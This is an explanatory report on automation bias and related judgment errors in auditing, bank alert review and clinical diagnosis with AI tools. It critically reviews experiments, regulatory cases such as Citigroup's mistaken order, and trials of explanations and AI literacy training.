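Both groups of auditors agreed about equally that their firm considered the source credible, so a survey asking whether staff knew the firm had approved the tool would have missed the problem. Both groups also rated management's evidence more highly when it came from the uniform procedure, but these higher ratings went with smaller adjustments only when the AI system had contradicted the evidence. A bank reviewer might similarly let a customer's tidy paperwork outweigh a model's alert, but not the same concern from a colleague.

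The experiment has two weaknesses. The analysis of 170 participants excludes 29 people who answered questions about the set-up incorrectly, and if they are included, the interaction between the source of the evidence and the client's method is no longer statistically significant. An estimate of loan losses also has no known correct answer, so although auditors should have given identical evidence the same weight, the gap could partly reflect auditors who deferred too readily to the human specialist.

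In the working paper *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) tested a remedy on 98 audit managers. The client was an insurer, and the audit firm's evidence suggested that its reserve for claims was $28 million too low. Some managers received a brief outline of the specialist's method and assumptions. Others also received a section on the specific factors behind the specialist's forecast of how much people would travel, which affects the number of car accidents.

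| Experiment | Condition | Average adjustment, human specialist ($ million) | Average adjustment, AI system ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* | Client relied on staff judgment | 22.13 | 19.94 |
| *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* | Client used a uniform procedure | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| Commerford and Holman | Brief explanation | 19.20 | 12.76 |
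| Commerford and Holman | Detailed explanation | 15.74 | 16.66 |

The detailed explanation closed the gap between the human specialist and the AI system. About half of the change came from managers giving the AI evidence more weight, and the rest from managers giving the human specialist less. Neither shift alone was statistically significant at the usual level. The result is promising if the aim is for auditors to judge evidence on its merits, but it is weak grounds for a firm to expect bigger adjustments in response to its AI system.

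Familiarity with AI may also matter. Only 4% of the audit seniors had worked with an AI system on an audit. In *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, managers whose own companies used AI recorded larger adjustments when the auditor used AI than when the auditor did not. These managers were on the client's side, and companies that use AI may differ from others in many ways. Still, the result suggests that reviewers who now work with AI every day may not react as the seniors did.

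### Red flags from a test that someone else built

Auditors can trust a tool and still fail to act on what it finds. The working paper *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 173 auditors in the Netherlands, who had an average of 4.5 years' experience. The auditors judged whether a client's sales figure was reasonable, and most received five charts. Four were consistent with the reported sales growth, but the fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as the numbers of customers and employees. A company that reports rising sales while its operations shrink may be committing fraud.

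One group helped develop the test. They wrote down what data they would use and where they would find it, read that they had spent many hours on the work, and made one of the harmless charts. A second group read that a colleague named Sam had built the charts. A third group also got Sam's charts, along with a memo listing the hours Sam had spent choosing, collecting and checking the data. All three groups then worked from the same five charts. They also read that the work was about to go over budget and that a filing deadline was near.

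Li and colleagues recorded whether the auditor wanted any additional testing, and whether the auditor followed up on the red flag itself by testing it, asking the client's management about it or telling the audit manager.

| Group | Wanted additional testing | Took the red flag further |
|---|---|---|
| Helped develop the test | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the test | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the test with a memo | 34% | 47% |

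The difference between 54% and 26% is statistically significant, but with about 35 people in each of those groups, it means roughly 19 auditors against nine. The difference in the share who took the red flag further, 37% against 21%, is only marginally significant.

The memo more than doubled the share of auditors who escalated the red flag, from 21% to 47%, but the rise in those who wanted additional testing, from 26% to 34%, could be due to chance (p = 0.21). NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, a press release on the version published in 2025, cites the 34% and calls it "substantially better" than the result without the memo. The working paper better supports the narrower claim that the memo made auditors more likely to raise the problem with somebody. Telling a manager takes less of a strained budget than more testing, which may be why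 the memo affected escalation but not testing.

Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned the inconsistency or how reliable they thought the charts were. So the auditors who inherited the test seem to have noticed the problem about as often as the others but acted on it less. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own. The group that helped develop the test rated this feeling at 4.74 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.63 for the group that inherited it. The study's statistical analysis links lower ownership to less testing, but it does not show that the memo worked by raising ownership across the whole group. The memo helped only auditors who scored above average on empathy, a finding that rests on small subgroups.

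A fifth of the participants received the underlying data but no charts. Of these, 53% followed up on the red flag, compared with 21% of those who inherited the charts. The group without charts did about as well as the group that helped develop the test, but spent roughly 40% longer on the data.

Bank reviewers nearly always inherit their tools from a vendor or a central data team, and they cannot all help build them. A short account of who built a rule, what data they used and how they tested it would take little effort to provide. It may have less effect in a bank, where the developer is often a stranger at another company and the reviewer sees alerts from the same rule every day.

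### Experts who feel out of date

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that some algorithm aversion is self-protection. Experienced auditors built their careers on accounting knowledge and judgment, and their firms now emphasise digital skills that many of them lack. Discounting advice that relies on AI helps them defend the value of what they know.

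In the first of two experiments, published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, highly experienced auditors ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about why their strongest skill was important, and others about why their weakest was. Next, they assessed an aggressive discount rate that a client's management had used to value an asset. A valuation specialist advised all of them that the rate was aggressive, but the specialist's reliance on AI varied.

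Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI, and considered the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the advice in this way. In the second experiment, which added a neutral task, auditors who had written about their strongest skill gave the AI-based advice more weight than those who had described their commute.

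Moone (2026), in *Study*, a university news article, adds that the participants came from audit firms in the Netherlands and worked on paper, in person. Moone quotes one of the researchers as saying that the effects were "really strong", but neither this article nor the account by Peecher and colleagues gives their size or reports whether they outlasted the session, which matters for a reviewer who handles alerts all year. The exercise takes only a few minutes, so trying it is easy to justify. Peecher and colleagues present it as a supplement to training in AI skills.

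### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, a UK-regulated part of the US bank, meant to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million. The trader typed the amount into the quantity field instead of the value field, and created a basket worth US$444 billion.

According to FCA (2024), the trading system then opened a single window containing 711 warning messages, but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader did not realise that the order was wrong and overrode all the soft warnings, which a trader can dismiss. Two hard blocks, which nobody could override, stopped US$248 billion of the order. A final window then showed the total value of the rest, US$196 billion according to Global Relay's *Citi incurs £61.6m in fines for lack of effective trading controls*, and the trader clicked "OK". Other controls stopped a further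 US$7 billion. The remaining US$189 billion went to a trading algorithm, and Citigroup sold US$1.4 billion of shares in European markets by mistake.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, fined it another £33,880,000 in its *Final Notice* (2024), citing breaches that included its rule on algorithmic trading. The Bank of England dates the failings from April 2018 to May 2022, so the regulators were punishing more than a trader's error on a single morning.

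The window's design is enough to explain how the trader missed the first set of warnings, whether or not years of false alarms had also dulled the trader's response. Even an attentive person who sees only 18 of 711 lines has little chance of finding the important one. FX News Group's *FCA fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited £27.7M* repeats the regulator's criticism that poor design let the trader override the alert without scrolling down, and that no hard block covered the basket as a whole.

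The trader's mistake at the final window is harder to explain by layout, because the window showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader had just dismissed hundreds of messages and may have seen one more request for confirmation as a formality.

The trader was entering an order, whereas a compliance reviewer judges someone else's transactions. But an alert screen can hide its most serious item in the same way if it lists, in no particular order, every rule a customer has triggered. Putting that item first and asking for a separate decision on it would address the flaw without relying on the reviewer to read patiently through the whole list.

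### When doubting the system makes things worse

A firm worried about automation bias may tell its reviewers to question the system more often. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of the system's correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. After a course, the reviewer doubts all advice more but is no better at telling correct advice from wrong, and now accepts 87% of the correct advice and 51% of the wrong advice.

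If half of the system's advice is wrong, the reviewer's mistakes fall from about 38 to 32 per 100 recommendations. If only a tenth is wrong, mistakes rise from about 12 to 17, because the reviewer now rejects far more correct advice. A training exercise with many planted errors can therefore make a course look successful even though the course will increase mistakes in the real queue.

The effect of doubt also depends on the software's output. If the software recommends closing an alert, a doubtful reviewer opens the file and may find a problem, but if it only raises the alert, that reviewer is more likely to close it. General advice to challenge the software encourages both responses.

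Auditors face a similar problem because they weigh the system's evidence against a client's. In the experiments by Commerford and colleagues and by Peecher and colleagues, auditors who discounted evidence from their own firm's AI tool were less sceptical of the client as a result, and ended up closer to management's preferred figure.

Remedies for under-reliance risk causing over-reliance. The experiments on detailed explanations, development memos and writing about one's strengths all used evidence that gave auditors good reason to act. None included a comparable red flag that auditors should have dismissed, so a remedy that made people accept any red flag would have appeared just as effective. Before adopting one of these remedies, a bank could test it on planted cases that include both harmless and suspicious alerts, and count how many of each its reviewers escalate.

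## How scores, explanations and first impressions shape the reading of evidence

A reviewer who opens a flagged file has usually already seen the model's score or recommendation. That information should affect how the reviewer reads the rest of the file, because the model has a track record. In the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, 5% are suspicious overall, compared with 19% of those the model recommends escalating, so a recommendation to escalate should multiply the odds that an alert is suspicious by 4.5.

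A reviewer who moves from 5% to 19% has read the recommendation correctly. One who moves to 60% has multiplied the odds by 28.5, treating the recommendation as about six times as strong as it is. This error affects the rest of the review. Suppose the file also contains a contract that explains the payment, and such contracts are ten times as common in harmless cases as in suspicious ones. The first reviewer's estimate falls to about 2% and the second's to 13%. If a missed case does as much harm as 30 needless escalations, an alert is worth escalating when the probability that the case is suspicious is above roughly 3%. The first reviewer will therefore close the alert and the second will escalate it, although both gave the contract the same weight.

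### Anchoring on the score

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little away from it. In a well-known 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked participants what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, but people who saw it stop at 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

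In the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) objects to calling it anchoring bias when people follow AI advice, because the advice carries information. He criticises two experiments that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the second experiment, the AI's accuracy on the main task was about 60%. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who did not, and the researchers took this as evidence of anchoring bias.

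Collins replies that the workers made sensible use of what they knew. To avoid any loss when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely, and so lose its help when it was right. When it was right, workers with AI predictions did better than workers without them. He also points out that in the conditions where people followed fewer wrong predictions, they also followed fewer correct ones.

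He is right that a bank cannot call a reviewer biased merely for following a recommendation that turned out to be wrong. But that does not excuse a reviewer who moves to 60% when the model's record supports 19%. That reviewer may be anchoring, or may be mistaken about the model's accuracy. Publishing the model's error rate should help correct that mistake but may do little about anchoring.

To test for anchoring, a bank could give two groups of reviewers the same planted case with different scores. Different scores should lead to different estimates, so the bank has to work out how large a gap to expect. Suppose that 10% of its alerts with a score of 40 prove suspicious, and 30% of those with a score of 80. The higher score then multiplies the odds by nearly four. If reviewers who see a score of 40 put the probability at 20% on average, those who see 80 should put it at about 49%. If they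 instead average 75%, they gave the score too much weight, and if they average 30%, they gave it too little.

This calculation treats the score and the file as separate evidence. If the model based its score on the same transactions that the reviewer reads, the gap should be smaller. A reviewer who could weigh those transactions perfectly would have no reason to change their assessment because of the score.

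Collins believes people more often give AI advice too little weight than too much. He cites a 2024 analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This result doesn't show which error is more common, because a team can do worse by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice.

### Nine biases at three stages of supervision

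The objection applies less to another kind of anchoring, which affects examiners after they have told a bank to fix a problem. Jansen and Aelen (2015), in *Biases in supervision*, a study published by De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, warn that a supervisor may judge progress against the starting position. For example, if a bank cuts its backlog of unreviewed alerts from 10,000 to 4,000, the examiner might be satisfied with the 60% reduction, although 4,000 unreviewed alerts may still be a serious risk. The size of the old backlog doesn't help the examiner decide how large a backlog is acceptable.

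Anchoring is one of nine biases that Jansen and Aelen assign to three stages of a supervisor's work.

| Stage | Bias | What a supervisor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Halo effect | Credit a firm or its directors with many good qualities after one good experience, or with bad ones after a bad experience |
| Identifying risks | Confirmation bias | Listen selectively and leave out information that conflicts with an existing view |
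| Identifying risks | Availability bias | Look for familiar problems and miss unfamiliar ones |
| Assessing risks | Information bias | Ask for more analysis instead of intervening, even if the answer would not change the decision |
| Assessing risks | Single outcome calculation | Judge a risk from one scenario without exploring others |
| Assessing risks | Ambiguity aversion | Simplify a complex risk until it seems manageable |
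| Reducing risks | Illusion of control | Feel too sure that an intervention will work when the risk is beyond the supervisor's influence |
| Reducing risks | Anchoring effect | Accept progress since the starting point as good enough |
| Reducing risks | Impact bias | Overestimate how badly a measure would affect the firm, and take no measure |

Jansen and Aelen compiled the list from published research and their own experience as supervisors. They did not run experiments, and their examples are illustrations rather than real cases. The list is therefore useful as a set of errors to look for, but it does not show which are common or do the most harm.

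The stages are also less separate than the table suggests. Jansen and Aelen themselves say that halo effects and anchoring can influence how supervisors gather information, particularly supervisors who have come to identify with the firms they oversee. A reviewer of AI-generated alerts sees the score, a possible anchor, at the start.

### Finding what the alert predicts

Confirmation bias starts with a first impression and grows when that impression guides what the reviewer looks at next. Suppose an alert lists three reasons for its score: a large cash deposit, a new account and a transfer abroad. The reviewer finds all three in the account records and concludes that the file supports the alert, although the score already reflected them. The reviewer never opens the folder containing papers that show the deposit came from the sale of a house.

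A recommendation to close an alert can lead the reviewer to look for evidence that supports closing it. For example, the reviewer may look for a normal salary and a long-standing address, find both, and stop before reaching the payments that do not fit that profile.

A customer's country can create the first impression before any model is involved. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine anti-money-laundering specialists for *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*. One said that money from a country on the official high-risk list could draw such intense questioning that one might doubt whether any good business came from there. The same specialist considered transactions acceptable if they came from countries seen as low-risk.

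Asking more questions where the risk is higher is sensible, and international standards call for it. But reviewers who question only one group of customers will find irregularities only in that group, and may take this as proof that they chose the right group. Ogbeide and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias may contribute to this, but they inferred the bias from interviews and did not measure it.

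Their paper also reports a survey of 1,497 specialists, made up of five single-question polls in LinkedIn groups that each drew between 250 and 576 answers. In one poll, 72% of 490 respondents said recognising standard money-laundering indicators was the most useful way to form a suspicion. In another, 54% of 344 said their organisation's policy most influenced the quality of their risk assessments. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and they may not match how those people search a file.

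A reviewer may also produce a one-sided file to avoid trouble with the regulator. One specialist told the interviewers that, without complete assurance that a transaction was genuine, it was safer to report it even if nothing linked it directly to money laundering. That specialist may have looked at both sides of the evidence and still decided to report, a decision that training in confirmation bias would not change.

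A supervisor can look for signs of confirmation bias in a reviewer's notes, which may list every indicator the reviewer found but none that the reviewer checked for and did not find. Planted cases are a better test. A bank could prepare two files that differ only in the score. Each would contain one document that supports suspicion and one that offers an innocent explanation, and the system's log would show which documents reviewers opened. Reviewers who see the higher score may reasonably spend longer on the file, but they should open both documents.

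### The halo of a sophisticated tool

The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality influence judgments of other qualities. A bank may have good reasons to admire a vendor's technology, but those reasons don't show whether the data behind a particular alert are correct.

Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors assessed a client's valuation of a business unit. The researchers planted errors and inconsistent assumptions that made the valuation too high. They told some auditors that the partner in charge considered earlier audits too sceptical, and others that the partner considered those audits not sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

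When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who believed their tool was sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner, while auditors who believed the same tool was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's description made no difference.

The halo therefore depended on what the supervisor seemed to want. The researchers suggest that auditors with a sophisticated tool expected the partner to think better of them for reaching the client's preferred conclusion. If so, a manager who complains about too many escalations while praising the new system may create the same conditions in a compliance team. The evidence is thin, however. If the 84 auditors were divided evenly among the four combinations, each group had only 21 people, and the article does not report the size of the effect.

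The result seems to contradict the experiments in which auditors discounted evidence because it came from an AI system, but in both cases the auditors ended up closer to the client's figure. Auditors may be more consistent in accepting reasons to agree with the client than in their attitude to technology.

The halo effect might show up in the working papers when an auditor cites the tool's reputation instead of testing an assumption. A firm could check for this by giving two groups of auditors the same output from the same tool, telling one group that the tool is advanced and the other that it is ordinary.

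Examiners can also be impressed by sophisticated systems. Jansen and Aelen cite the Turner Review, the UK regulator's 2009 report on the financial crisis, as evidence that supervisory authorities had trusted mathematical models of risk too much, though they do not blame the crisis on bias alone. An examiner who admires a bank's new monitoring system may likewise ask too few questions about the data that go into it.

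### Confidence that does not track accuracy

Overconfidence means being surer of one's judgments than their accuracy justifies. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, measured it in 80 bank employees responsible for anti-money-laundering work, who averaged 6.7 years' experience. For comparison, they tested 75 business students with no experience of the work.

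All participants read 12 short descriptions based on real court cases, half of which had ended in a conviction. The descriptions came without an AI score. For each one, participants said whether they saw suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction for money laundering, and rated their confidence in that answer from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty).

The bank employees were right 50.1% of the time and the students 51.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were about 19 percentage points more confident than they were accurate. When the bank employees said they were completely certain, they were right only about 65% of the time.

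Ogbeide and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The bank employees scored 0.297, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by guessing every answer and always giving a confidence of 50%.

Their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers needed rechecking. On average, it was only 1.6 percentage points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. A supervisor who rechecked only the cases reviewers felt unsure about would have missed many mistakes.

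The bank employees saw suspicious activity in about 66% of the cases that ended in a conviction and in about 66% of those that did not. In signal detection terms, these rates give a d′ of practically zero, meaning the employees could not tell the two kinds of case apart, and a c of about −0.4, meaning they leaned towards suspicion.

The 12 cases were unusually misleading, and anyone who relied on the standard indicators was bound to do badly. In eight of them, the customer, product and country all matched official high-risk profiles, but only three of those eight ended in a conviction, compared with three of the other four. The results therefore do not show that compliance staff are no better than a coin toss.

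A court's verdict is also a doubtful test of whether a bank should have reported a case. A bank must report a reasonable suspicion, which takes much less evidence than a conviction, and an acquittal does not prove that the money was clean. Some of the cases counted as false alarms may therefore have deserved a report.

The students leaned towards suspicion just as much, so the habits of compliance work cannot fully explain that tendency. The test may also have caused some of the overconfidence, since people tend to be overconfident on difficult questions. The gap might be smaller than 19 points on an ordinary queue. But Ogbeide and colleagues suggest that the lack of feedback in compliance work stops experience from improving judgment.

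An overconfident reviewer writes a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports and sees no need for a second opinion. A bank could detect this by asking reviewers how likely each of their decisions on planted cases is to be correct. If a reviewer is 90% sure of 50 decisions but only 35 (70%) are correct, the reviewer is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

### Explanations and the feeling of understanding

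Many systems show explanations alongside their scores to help reviewers. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such explanations improve decisions about fraud. Three professional analysts reviewed real past card transactions from an online retailer. Nearly all had mid-range scores, which don't clearly mark a transaction as fraudulent or legitimate, so the retailer sends them to people for review. About 15% were fraudulent.

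The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. In one they saw only the transaction data, and in another they also saw the model's score. In three more they also saw an explanation listing the features that had contributed most to the score, produced by a different common method in each condition. In the last two, the explanations were fakes that listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

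The score alone cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51 and raised accuracy from 77% to 82%. Adding a genuine explanation brought the time back up to between 58 and 67 seconds, but did not significantly change accuracy or the money lost through wrong decisions. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

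Participants rated the fake explanations as poor, but made about as good decisions with them as with the genuine ones. A user satisfaction survey would have favoured the genuine explanations without showing that they made no measurable difference to the results.

As in the invented queue, accuracy is misleading here, because an analyst who approved every transaction would have scored about 85%, more than the real analysts did under any condition. The share of frauds they caught is more informative, at 49% with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with a genuine explanation. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be due to chance, but the experiment cannot rule out that the explanations did harm. With two of the three explanation methods, the analysts also rejected significantly fewer transactions, which suggests that the explanations changed their criterion more than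 their sensitivity.

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. The conditions also ran in stages, and the analysts' confidence rose during the experiment, so practice may explain some of the increase. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested only explanations that list features. Other kinds might work better, especially if they make the evidence quicker to check.

The effect of an explanation can also depend on what is wrong with the decision. For *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they had applied for credit and to judge whether an algorithm's decisions were correct. Each person saw five decisions, three of which were wrong.

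One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, but not how the algorithm used it. The other groups saw which features the algorithm considered and how they affected the decision, in some cases with details about the data. One of these groups also saw the exact rule. The table gives the first group's results and, for each of the others, the difference from the first group in percentage points.

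| Outcome | Data only | Features | Features and data details | Features, data details and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted too much reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that the algorithm ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining the algorithm's logic slightly helped people notice incorrect data, unless they also saw the exact rule. It made them much worse at noticing that the logic was flawed, even as they became more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have hidden the error, or led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its logic instead of whether the logic made sense.

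The second possibility resembles the confirmation bias of the reviewer who finds all three of the alert's reasons in the file. Similarly, an explanation of the filter for cash deposits above $10,000 would help a reviewer confirm that a deposit was over the limit, but might distract the reviewer from deposits just below it.

The participants were consumers, and people who review alerts every day may be better at questioning a rule. The researchers also used their own simplified model to decide which decisions were wrong. Participants could spot the incorrect data by comparing two entries, but in the two cases of flawed logic they had to judge the applicant's creditworthiness themselves. The effects may not be the same size at a bank, but the difference between the types of error is a good reason to test explanations with flawed rules as well as incorrect data.

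### A well-written case for the wrong answer

Newer systems can write up the whole case. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested an AI agent, a language model that gathered evidence with a fixed set of tools and then gave a verdict with written reasons. It investigated 60 simulated mobile money transactions, half of them fraudulent, that had received uncertain scores from a conventional model. The agent had access to those scores.

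The agent was right in 39 cases. Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave the right answer in 43. The agent departed from that rule in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, often while giving a coherent explanation.

In one case, an account had received money from nine different senders, and someone then tried to withdraw a large sum through it. The conventional model put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. It still classified the fraudulent transaction as legitimate, because the transaction resembled a past legitimate one more closely than a past fraud.

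The difference between 39 and 43 correct answers could be due to chance, and the agent used Llama 3.3 70B, which is much weaker than the best language models now available. The study had no human reviewers, so it did not test whether people would believe the agent. Its results still show that an explanation can mention the right evidence, read well and reach the wrong conclusion.

In all eight departures, the score pointed to fraud, but the agent cleared the transaction because it resembled a legitimate one. The agent's argument would have looked reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one file, but a supervisor who compared all eight with the correct answers could have seen that the agent relied too much on one weak clue.

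## Teaching supervisors about bias and about AI

In Sharma's test, the AI agent consistently erred by clearing transactions that resembled past legitimate ones. A supervisor who knew this could warn reviewers. Courses on AI try to teach supervisors about such errors, and courses on bias try to teach them about the errors people make. Neither kind of course is certain to change decisions, since a reviewer who can define automation bias correctly can still approve a wrong recommendation.

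### What the courses contain

A bias course usually starts by naming and defining the biases. Once a team knows the term "automation bias", a supervisor can raise the problem when discussing a particular file without accusing the reviewer of laziness.

Examples then show what the bias looks like on the job. A trainer might use Starling's sanctions screen to show that a control can run every night without an alert and still be faulty. But people may learn the example and miss the general point. A supervisor who has studied Starling may test the sanctions list every quarter and never think to test the fraud filter.

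Personal feedback tells people about their own decisions, which live work seldom does. Suppose a trainer gives a reviewer 20 planted cases, five with wrong recommendations, and then shows the reviewer that they followed four of those five recommendations. The reviewer can no longer assume that the course is about other people.

AI literacy training teaches how models work and how they fail. A screening tool may miss a name that has several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A model trained on last year's payments may misjudge a customer who has since changed business, and a language model may describe a document that is not in the file. Because reviewers learn where to look, this training is more likely than a general warning to raise d′, their ability to tell suspicious cases from harmless ones. A general warning may only shift c, the amount of evidence they demand. The training has to match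 the system in use, since a course on chatbots will do little for someone who supervises a rule-based filter for cash deposits.

### Why people miss their own bias

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people considered themselves less prone than others to a range of biases. Some participants who had rated their personal qualities as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading how a common bias could have inflated them.

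One explanation is that people look for bias by examining their own thoughts, where it leaves little trace. A reviewer who closed an alert because the model recommended it will remember true facts that support the decision. They can't remember payment records they never opened, so they can review their reasoning honestly and find nothing wrong. A course can make this worse if it leaves the reviewer feeling sure that they have checked for bias.

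Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, and then a case to diagnose. The 185 students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change.

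The students could evidently tell that the chatbot had changed their answers. Hayden and colleagues also conclude that the students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings only weakly support this, because the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped. The exercise had no group that skipped the lecture, so it does not show whether the lecture made any difference. It does suggest that a bank would learn little by asking reviewers how much the model had influenced them, since those it had helped and those it had misled might give much the same answer.

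### What the 2010 verdict rested on

Parasuraman and Manzey had little direct evidence about courses when they concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The clearest support comes from the experiment with professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. Besides comparing crews with solo pilots, the researchers tested explicit training about automation bias and on-screen prompts to verify automated information. They found no effect from either the training or the prompts.

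The earlier experiment with students was more encouraging. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias and its associated errors reduced commission errors, but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey do not mention this finding in their review. The finding does not strictly contradict them, because training can reduce a bias without preventing it, but a bank would still want a course that cut commission errors.

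The two experiments are hard to reconcile. A short course may not change professional pilots' established habits, whereas the students were learning the task and the warning together. The training may also have had a modest effect on the pilots that went undetected, since researchers can rarely recruit many professional crews.

Training plausibly helps more with commission errors because a wrong directive from the system can itself remind the operator of the lesson. When the system fails to signal a problem, the operator has to remember to look without any cue. In a bank, a reviewer who has taken a course may hesitate over a recommendation to close an alert, but nothing prompts the same reviewer to think about transactions that never triggered one. A supervisor who wants people to look for those transactions has to put the search into somebody's work plan.

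The students may also have followed fewer wrong directives only because the training made them suspicious of every directive, correct ones included.

### Twenty hours of AI literacy

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a much longer course. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. To take part, they needed at least ten hours of training, including hands-on practice, according to *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, FindATrial's copy of the trial's registry entry.

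Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes a case. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Twenty-two physicians were offered the model's own recommendations, and the other 22 were offered versions in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

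| Measure | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed cases account for the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score, the gap on those cases was about 23 points.

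The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training left physicians well short of being able to neutralise bad advice. It doesn't show that the training failed, because both groups had taken the course and untrained physicians might have lost the same 11.6 points, or 25. Testing the training itself would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each split between sound and flawed recommendations.

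It is less clear how much of the gap is due to automation bias, the explanation given in the trial's conclusion. Physicians who received flawed advice on a case could be misled, but they also lacked the correct advice that the other group had. That lack alone could lower scores substantially. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial in Pakistan with 58 AI-trained physicians, compared those who could use a language model with those who had only conventional resources. Physicians with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that benefit on half of the cases would reduce the average by about 14 points, even if no physician believed any of the planted errors.

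The figure may match the adjusted gap by coincidence. The two trials tested different groups, and scores were much higher in the later one. If the whole loss fell on the flawed cases, physicians still averaged about 62% on them, well above the 42.6% that others scored without AI. The cases may have been easier, or the flawed recommendations may have contained useful material alongside the error. A third group with no recommendations would have separated the harm of bad advice from the absence of good advice. Wickens and colleagues included such a group in their process control simulation.

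A bank's reviewers would also meet errors far less often than the physicians did. Half of the recommendations in the study were wrong, so a careful physician had a fair chance of catching an error early and becoming wary. In the invented queue, where one recommended closure in 153 is wrong, a reviewer might finish the course, find no error for weeks and gradually return to old habits. ChatGPT-4o is far behind current systems, but its age matters less because the researchers wrote the errors in themselves.

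### Whether training helps people use good advice

The paper on the related trial in Pakistan ends by calling for AI education, but the trial measured the value of access to a language model. It did not test education either, because every participant had taken a course.

One could try to fill the gap by comparing the trial in Pakistan with one that did not require a course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes such a trial from 2024, in which 50 physicians also diagnosed up to six cases. The median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from access to a model, which may suggest that the course taught them to use it well.

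The results differ mostly because physicians working without AI scored 74% in one trial and 42.6% in the Pakistan trial. The model therefore had much more room to raise scores in Pakistan. Physicians who used it scored similarly in both trials.

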